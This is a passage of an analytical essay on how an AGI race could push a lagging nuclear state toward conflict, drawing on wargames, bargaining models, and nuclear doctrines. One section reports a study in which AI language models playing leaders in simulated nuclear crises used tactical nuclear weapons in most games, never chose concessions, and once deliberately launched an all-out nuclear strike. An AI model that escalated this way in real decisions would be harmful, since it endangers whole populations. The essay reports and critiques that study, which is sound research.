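*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and AI companies. According to Katzke and Futerman, the runners-up in the game regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a state that had fallen behind would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its autonomy after the winner deployed its AI.

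The game gives some support to the commitment problem, since players turned to force when they had no guarantee about the future. But its players know that transformative AI is possible and that its arrival will decide the game, whereas real governments may not believe this until very late. The players also don't lose their own cities if they misjudge the risk.

### Crises played by AI models

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a strategist at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

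The two states were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a bigger army. On each turn, the models playing them assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. At the nuclear levels, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would make the chosen action more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

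At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and a side threatened the other's cities in 76 percent. An all-out nuclear attack happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

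GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons more often when the game had a deadline. In the open-ended games it used them 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a known deadline, when the side with less territory would lose, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. This resembles the difference between a slow decline and a sudden one. But the deadline games also had more frightening stories. Payne told the players in one that hesitating meant total annihilation, and in another that defeat could mean prison or execution for their leaders. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

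### Did the prompts supply the reasoning?

Two of Payne's scenarios involve a declining power and a rising one, so they come closest to the AGI race. He reports strong support for the prediction that declining powers fight to preserve their status. He also reports that in all of these games, the models' output mentioned windows of opportunity closing and acting before the balance shifted.

The prompts contained much of this reasoning. Payne told the declining state that appearing weak would speed up its decline and that backing down would set off a cascade of challenges around the world. He told the rising state that this was its opportunity. When the models wrote that they could not risk looking weak, he counted those statements as evidence for the theory. Claude, playing a rising power, cited the prompt as its reason, writing that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not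 come again".

Payne also made the same state the aggressor in every game. In one of the two scenarios that state was the declining power, so he had decided in advance that it would be the side pressing for advantage. The rules encouraged escalation too, because territory usually shifted each turn towards the side that had chosen the more aggressive action, and a big enough lead won the game. A player could not give up influence and carry on as a smaller but secure country, which is what accepting decline would mean for a nuclear-armed state.

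Payne anticipates the objection that he primed the models, at least with Cold War history. He replies that each model played both sides, and that three models with the same information behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its power-transition games without going beyond a limited nuclear strike. When it played itself in a scenario that also warned of a cascade if it backed down, neither side went past nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

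Payne's reply shows that the prompts did not determine how far a player would go. It does not rule out that the prompts supplied the models' reasons, on which his findings about power transition largely rest. Payne also notes that such models are trained on the literature of strategy. Even with neutral prompts, they might repeat what Organski and Schelling wrote, which would be weak evidence that real governments think that way.

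Payne's numbers also need care, because at most six of the 21 games were about power transition and some of his counts are inconsistent. For example, he reports eight comeback victories in one place and twelve in another. He cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models in a simulated US–China crisis were more aggressive than human national security experts and easily swayed by how researchers described the situation. A high rate of nuclear use among models is therefore weak evidence of how often human leaders would take the same risks.

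A fairer test would change only the future that the prompt describes for the declining state. In one version, backing down would lead to collapse. In another, the state would lose influence abroad but stay rich, independent and safe behind its nuclear weapons. If the models escalated equally in both, Payne's results would be much stronger evidence that decline itself drives escalation. If they escalated only in the first, his results would mostly reflect the prompt's warnings of collapse. His code is public, so other researchers could run this test.

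## When accumulated losses begin to look existential

A state that falls behind in AGI would probably lose its position gradually. It might lose export markets, then an ally, then the ability to protect a distant client state, and none of these losses alone would justify a nuclear crisis. Its leaders could still decide that the next loss threatened their survival. When they would decide this depends on what they think they are losing, and on whether they lose it in small steps or all at once.

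### Four things a government may fear losing

An existential loss, as defined earlier, could end the state, the regime or the government's freedom to decide its own affairs. A nuclear-armed government may also fear losing its deterrent.

A country can lose its autonomy, its regime or its nuclear weapons without losing everything else. Japan survived as a state after 1945 and kept its emperor, but American occupiers ran it for nearly seven years and drafted its constitution. Finland kept most of its territory and its elected parliament after the Second World War, but for decades it avoided foreign policies that might anger Moscow. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990 and stayed independent. The Soviet Union's regime collapsed in 1991 and the state then dissolved, although its nuclear forces were intact.

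Nuclear weapons protect a state much better than they protect a regime whose own citizens turn against it, and they offer little protection against a foreign company that controls the software a country runs on. Leaders don't always distinguish between these dangers, though. The Chinese Communist Party teaches that China would be weak and divided without it, so its leaders may treat a danger to the party as a danger to the country. They also have personal reasons to fear losing power.

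### Why small losses may never provoke a response

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, illustrates salami tactics with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then starts wading, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments have the same trouble enforcing their commitments. No state goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, so a rival can test a commitment with a small trespass, call it an accident if anyone objects, and go further if nobody does.

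The Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted in the 1940s of having cut off his opponents "like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, applies the term to states that make repeated small gains, each too minor to provoke serious retaliation. They do this by fait accompli, changing the situation without the other side's consent, so that it must accept the change or start a fight to undo it. The article cites the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by threatening force.

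According to *Salami Tactics*, a state has most reason to use salami tactics when retaliation would badly hurt its rival, the rival could hardly reverse the gain, the gain is easy to make, the rival has little fear of further gains, and further gains are in fact possible. An AGI leader facing a nuclear-armed rival would easily meet most of these conditions. Its hardest task would be to keep the rival from fearing further gains, because rivals tend to overestimate each other's ambitions and the leader's advantage would be visibly growing.

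Salami tactics fail when the state using them misjudges how much the other side cares. Schelling thought the Soviet Union made this mistake in Cuba, where it built up its presence over a long time, apparently without realising that the Americans would tolerate only so much.

### A sequence of concessions

In the earlier illustration of preventive war, the laggard's position worsened whatever it did. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied a different problem, in which each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. In his model, two states divide a territory. In every period, one announces a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The more territory a state holds, the better its chance of winning a war in the next period.

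Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader and a laggard each start with half of a prize worth 1 a year, and that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share. Each year counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so winning the whole prize for good is worth 10. War reduces the laggard's payoff by 2, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to the laggard.

If the leader takes a slice of 0.02, the laggard has 0.48 this year. Next year a war would be worth 0.48 × 10 − 2 = 2.8 to it, so accepting the loss is worth 0.48 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3, exactly as much as fighting now. The laggard gains nothing by fighting, so it gives way. The two options are equal again the next year and the year after that if the leader takes another 0.02 each time.

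After 15 years the laggard is down to 0.2. War is then worth nothing to it, so the leader can take the rest at once. Fearon instead has the leader keep taking equal slices to the end, which would take 25 years. Giving way was at least as good for the laggard as fighting in every year, although it ends up with nothing. But if the leader had demanded 0.3 in the first year, the laggard would have fought, because 0.2 that year and nothing afterwards is far worse than the 3 that war was worth to it.

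The result changes if the laggard's ability to fight hardly depends on its share of the prize, as would be true of a state whose missiles stay safe whatever happens to its trade. For such a state, "winning" is best understood as prevailing in a crisis. Suppose its chance of prevailing falls by only 0.2 percentage points for every percentage point of the prize it gives up.

| Year | Laggard's share if each loss weakens it fully | Laggard's share if each loss weakens it little |
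|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the right-hand column, the laggard gives up more at first because each concession does less harm later. The concessions then shrink, and they stop when the laggard has a quarter of the prize. At that point it still has a 45 percent chance of prevailing, and the leader cannot take more without a fight. Fearon associates this kind of stable division with periods when defence is easier than attack, and he notes that many scholars think nuclear weapons have created such a period among the major powers.

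Fearon also shows that states resist harder over things that affect their future strength. If the prize brought only prestige and had no effect on the odds, the laggard would concede 0.2 at once and then stop. When the prize brings power, the laggard concedes only a tenth as much in the first year but must keep conceding after that. An AGI leader might therefore meet strong resistance over chips and much less over trade rules, even when the trade rules are worth more money.

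War can break out in this model when a small concession would sharply reduce the laggard's chance of winning and the leader would not be content with its share. Fearon's example is a river that protects a capital. The laggard may refuse to give up even a little land beyond the river because it expects to lose everything afterwards. If the leader is content with its share, it will stop at the river, and the drop in the laggard's chances will not by itself cause a war.

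With the numbers above, and if the leader also loses 2 by going to war, a leader holding half the prize would rather fight than stop there only if its chance of winning is above 70 percent. Above 75 percent, the laggard gives in without fighting, so war happens only between 70 and 75 percent. If the laggard thinks being dominated is as bad as winning is good, that range widens to between 70 and about 82 percent.

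For a nuclear-armed state that has fallen behind, the closest thing to a clear threshold is the loss of its secure second-strike capability, which would change its position all at once.

### Learning what the stronger state wants

In Fearon's model, both sides know everything about each other. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considered a declining state that does not know how much its rival wants. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight, but if the rival's aims are unlimited, it would rather fight, and as early as possible. Resisting early lets it fight while it is stronger but raises the risk of an unnecessary war. Powell finds that the declining state will generally make a series of concessions.

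His model was Britain in the 1930s. Britain let Germany put troops in the Rhineland in 1936 and take Austria and the Czech borderlands in 1938. In March 1939 Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands, which he could not justify as uniting Germans, and Britain then promised to defend Poland. Poland mattered less to British security than the fortified Czech border had, but by then the British government had learned what Hitler wanted.

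Suppose that a laggard would lose 3 units by going to war now. By giving way, it would lose 1 if the leader's aims are limited and 5 if they are unlimited, because in that case war would come later and on worse terms. The laggard should then fight once it thinks the chance of unlimited aims is above 50 percent. Suppose also that its initial estimate is 10 percent, and that a leader with limited aims would make each further demand half the time, while one with unlimited aims always would. The laggard's estimate rises to 18 percent after one demand, 31 after two, 47 after three and 64 after four. It therefore yields three times and resists the fourth demand, even if that is the smallest of the four.

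If an AGI leader made few demands, the laggard would learn little about its aims. The laggard would see data centres, new weapons and falling exports, which are consistent with both limited and unlimited aims. But as long as its nuclear arsenal is safe, the laggard loses little by waiting to find out.

### What nuclear states say they would fight over

Until 2024, Russia reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons only when "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lowered that threshold to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, as the Belfer Center points out.

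Pakistan has never published its nuclear doctrine. The best-known account of its thresholds for using nuclear weapons comes from two Italian physicists, Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Report on Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*. They visited Islamabad while Pakistan and India were close to war over an attack on the Indian parliament. Iqbal (2002) reported for the news agency IPS that they learned the thresholds from Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the body in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. COAT's *Economic Threat May Push Pakistan to Use Nuclear Weapons* lists all four thresholds.

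Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and it repeated the pledge in its arms-control white paper of November 2025. The Trump administration wrote in its 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The Biden administration dropped the phrase in 2022 but still wanted to deter a narrow range of very destructive non-nuclear attacks.

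| State | Non-nuclear events that could lead it to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Russia, 2024 | A conventional attack that critically threatens sovereignty or territory; actions that would disrupt its nuclear response; a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border |
| Pakistan, 2002 | Loss of a large part of its territory; destruction of a large part of its land or air forces; economic strangulation; political destabilisation or large-scale internal subversion |
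| United States, 2018 | Major attacks on civilians or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems |
| China, 2025 | None |

No state in the table threatens nuclear use because a rival is richer or has better technology. Pakistan comes closest by threatening it over economic strangulation, which covers Indian interference with its water supply. Each state's threats reflect its weaknesses. Pakistan is much smaller than India, so it has reason to threaten nuclear use over more kinds of loss.

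Governments often do not act on these statements. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops seized about 1,000 square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Moscow had also warned that letting Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia would change the nature of the conflict, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Ukraine fired them on 19 November 2024, the day Putin approved Russia's revised nuclear doctrine, and Russia responded by firing a medium-range missile without a nuclear warhead.

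Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones over the border in a single night. In June 2025 it used drones smuggled into Russia on lorries to destroy about ten aircraft at long-range bomber bases, according to American officials. Russia could have claimed that several of its conditions for nuclear use had been met.

*Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, predicted that the lower threshold would not make nuclear use in Ukraine more likely. It attributes the change partly to Russia's weakened conventional forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* interprets the change as an attempt to frighten Ukraine's Western partners.

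Pakistan has had a similar test. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that shares the rivers of the Indus basin. Pakistan said stopping or diverting its water would be an act of war. The two countries fought for four days in May, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. But India did not yet have the dams to hold back the largest rivers, so the economic threshold has not been fully tested.

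Pledges of restraint can also be misleading. The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but East German records opened after reunification described Warsaw Pact exercises that rehearsed using them early. Chinese strategists have debated whether China's pledge would hold if an enemy destroyed its nuclear missiles with conventional weapons.

Declarations are therefore a poor guide to when a government will use nuclear weapons. They are more useful for showing which losses it has considered and wants others to believe it would fight over.

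### Six losses an AGI leader could cause

The models suggest asking whether a loss is sudden, who caused it, and whether it can be reversed. A sudden loss is more likely to cause resistance than a gradual one. A government needs to know who caused a loss before it can punish anyone. Leaders who expect to lose something for good have a reason to act first, but once it is gone they have a reason to accept the loss, because retaliation would not bring it back.

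| Loss | Is it sudden? | Would the laggard know who caused it? | Is it reversible? | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological dependence | Only if the leader cuts off supply | Yes | Early on | Freedom to decide |
| Conventional inferiority | No | Yes | Slowly | Allies and claims abroad |
| Cyber access to civil infrastructure | Discovery can be | Often, after some time | Partly | Freedom to decide |
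| Political subversion | Rarely | Seldom for certain | Until the regime falls | The regime |
| Defeat over Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Hardly | The regime |
| Erosion of the second strike | Sometimes | Perhaps not in time | With years of work | All four |

A laggard becomes dependent on the leader's technology through thousands of purchases that its own companies choose to make, and the leader can then exploit that dependence without using force. In June 1945 French troops refused to leave a valley in northern Italy that their government wanted to annex. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left, and they withdrew. Schelling thought this pressure was safe because it was not quite hostile enough to provoke a violent response. Japan's reaction to the oil embargo shows that cutting off supplies can also lead to war. But Japan could seize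 other oil fields, and a laggard that lost access to the leader's AI would have nothing comparable to take.

Conventional inferiority also builds up slowly, and no single purchase of drones or ships is worth starting a war over. The growing gap probably changes the laggard's nuclear policy before it leads to any crisis. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first for much of the Cold War because it thought the Soviet army was too large to stop otherwise. A laggard that followed its example would expect to use nuclear weapons earlier in any war.

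Cyber access is hard to interpret because an intruder who is only watching may look the same as one preparing an attack. In February 2024 American agencies announced that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had got into energy, water and transport networks and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. They thought it wanted to be able to disrupt those networks in a war. Washington removed the intruders and warned the companies, so access alone has not provoked force. A blackout would be more dangerous. If one cut power to a missile base, Russia could claim that its rules on nuclear use applied.

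Political subversion threatens the regime directly, but nuclear weapons are of little use against it, because the state behind it can deny involvement and a nuclear strike would not restore the government's popularity. The main danger is that leaders will blame foreigners for unrest that started at home. Putin accused the US State Department of encouraging the Russian protests of 2011, and Chinese officials blamed foreign "black hands" for the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Such accusations would be easier to believe against an AGI leader with very persuasive AI systems, whether or not it had used them.

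### Taiwan

A defeat over Taiwan would be sudden and public, and everyone would know who caused it. China's leaders have told their people for decades that the island will rejoin the country. Beijing would also find it hard to accept a partial loss. Fearon notes that national feeling can make a territory indivisible, so that holding part of it is worth no more than holding none. In that case, even a small concession would be unsafe.

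The Communist Party has never governed Taiwan, however, so China would not be losing something it holds. As long as the present arrangement lasts, Beijing can say that unification is still coming. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted". An AGI leader could bring about the second condition without any declaration from Taipei, for instance by supplying Taiwan with enough autonomous weapons that Beijing could neither invade nor pressure it. Chinese leaders would have to decide for themselves when the last chance had gone, and because their position would erode gradually, they would have no clear moment to act until an arms delivery or a new base provided one.

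Beijing may also think it cares more about Taiwan than Washington does. In 1995 a senior Chinese general reportedly told a former American diplomat that Americans would not trade Los Angeles for Taipei.

A war over Taiwan could also threaten China's nuclear forces. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2017 that American air and naval attacks in such a war could destroy missiles, command posts and submarines that are also part of China's nuclear deterrent. Beijing might conclude that Washington was trying to disarm it. An AGI leader that could find and destroy these targets within days would make that conclusion more likely and leave less time to correct it.

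### Losing the ability to retaliate

If a laggard's nuclear weapons no longer worked as a deterrent, it would lose its protection against every other loss in the table. It also could no longer gamble on escalation, because a leader gives way in a nuclear crisis only if it fears for its own cities.

A laggard's deterrent may fail quickly even if the leader's sensors improve gradually. Suppose the laggard has 200 missiles and the leader has the same chance of destroying each one in a surprise attack.

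| Chance of destroying each missile | Missiles expected to survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 98% | 4 | 98% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.5% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |

If its sensors are no more than 98 percent reliable, a leader that attacks can be almost sure of losing at least one city, unless it can shoot down the surviving weapons. Above 98 percent, the risk falls steeply. The laggard can't see this happening, because the leader would never reveal whether its sensors were 98 or 99.9 percent reliable, and probably would not know. This uncertainty might lead the leader to attack out of overconfidence, or an anxious laggard to start a crisis while its threat to retaliate still worked.

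If it has time, the laggard can respond peacefully by building more missiles. With 400 missiles and a 99 percent chance of losing each, it would again have a 98 percent chance that at least one survived. China seems to have been preparing for this, since satellite images in 2021 showed about 300 new missile silos in its deserts.

States have lived through similar scares without gambling. In the 1970s and 1980s American submarines often trailed Soviet missile submarines undetected. Moscow learned how vulnerable it was partly from John Walker, an American sailor who spied for it, and responded by building quieter submarines and keeping them closer to home. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated, in *The End of MAD?*, that an American first strike could probably destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. The claim angered many Russians, but Moscow reacted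 by modernising its missiles. For most of the 1990s China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the whole of the United States, and it waited until it could build better ones.

In these cases the weaker state had years to repair its position, and it thought a surprise attack was unlikely. An AGI leader might give it less time. The table also assumes that each missile survives or fails independently. If a cyberattack could block the launch order, all the missiles would fail together, whether the state had 200 or 400. That would be a sudden jump like the one in Fearon's model, and the laggard might learn of it only when it tried to fire.

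A laggard might also mistake a malfunction for an attack. In October 2010 an American air force base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 of its nuclear missiles for most of an hour because of a badly fitted circuit card. American officers had no reason to expect an attack, so they looked for a fault. In a crisis with a state whose hackers they believed could do anything, a laggard's officers would have much more reason to assume they were under attack.

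Russia's conditions for nuclear use include actions that would disrupt its nuclear response, and the 2018 American review also mentions attacks on nuclear forces and their command systems. But both concern an enemy's actions. Russia lists a rival's missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and high-precision weapons only among the "military risks" that its deterrent is supposed to counter. If it followed its rules literally, Russia would tolerate an opponent quietly acquiring everything it needed for a disarming strike, until the opponent used any of it. Leaders who noticed this problem would have to either build more missiles or announce a new threshold.

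### Can a laggard draw a red line?

A state that wants to stop an AGI leader by threat has to say what would make it carry out the threat. Delaney notes that a nuclear strike is a single, recognisable event and that AI progress has no equivalent. Self-improving AI is not a clear line either, because companies already use AI to help build its successors, and its share of the work grows gradually. A leader could add computing power and enlarge its training runs in small steps, so the laggard would never have an obvious moment to act.

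Mazarr and his RAND colleagues see the same problem and draw a harsher conclusion. If neither side knows when the other's AI becomes intolerable, each will watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and a false alarm could start a war. They also think a leader that believed it could finish before its rival struck would hurry. Mazarr allows that all of this could change if a single decisive threshold appeared.

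Delaney gives two replies. First, ambiguity can also deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft in its airspace would have to do to be shot down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Second, a laggard can show gradually where its red line is, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate before anything worse.

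Nuclear states are often deliberately ambiguous. Russia's principles of deterrence include uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use, and the Arms Control Association has published the view that Pakistan's undeclared doctrine served it well. Schelling thought a state that could not defend every detail of a commitment might benefit from a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable", since the risk of an unpredictable response can also deter.

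These examples concern deterrence. Stopping an AI programme is compellence, because the leader's companies are already moving forward every month. Suppose that each expansion of the leader's data centres carries a 5 percent chance of setting off a crisis. A government that judged each expansion separately might approve all of them, and after ten the chance of a crisis would be about 40 percent. Like Schelling's child wading deeper one step at a time, the leader would have taken a large risk without ever deciding to.

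Ambiguity also leaves the laggard's own leaders without a rule for when to act. They can always wait another month, and any official who wants to act has to argue that the newest data centre differs from the last one. This favours acceptance as long as nothing shocking happens. It also means that a shock, such as the discovery of an implant in a command network, could lead leaders who have been uneasy for months to decide within hours.

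A laggard could draw a clearer line around its nuclear deterrent than around AI. It could announce that it would treat any intrusion into its launch network as the start of an attack, or demand that the leader stop trailing its missile submarines. The laggard would have some chance of noticing a violation, the leader could comply without slowing its AI companies, and Russia has already made a similar demand. But such a line would not cover satellites, which can track mobile missiles without touching anything the laggard owns, and it would show the leader how far it could safely go everywhere else.
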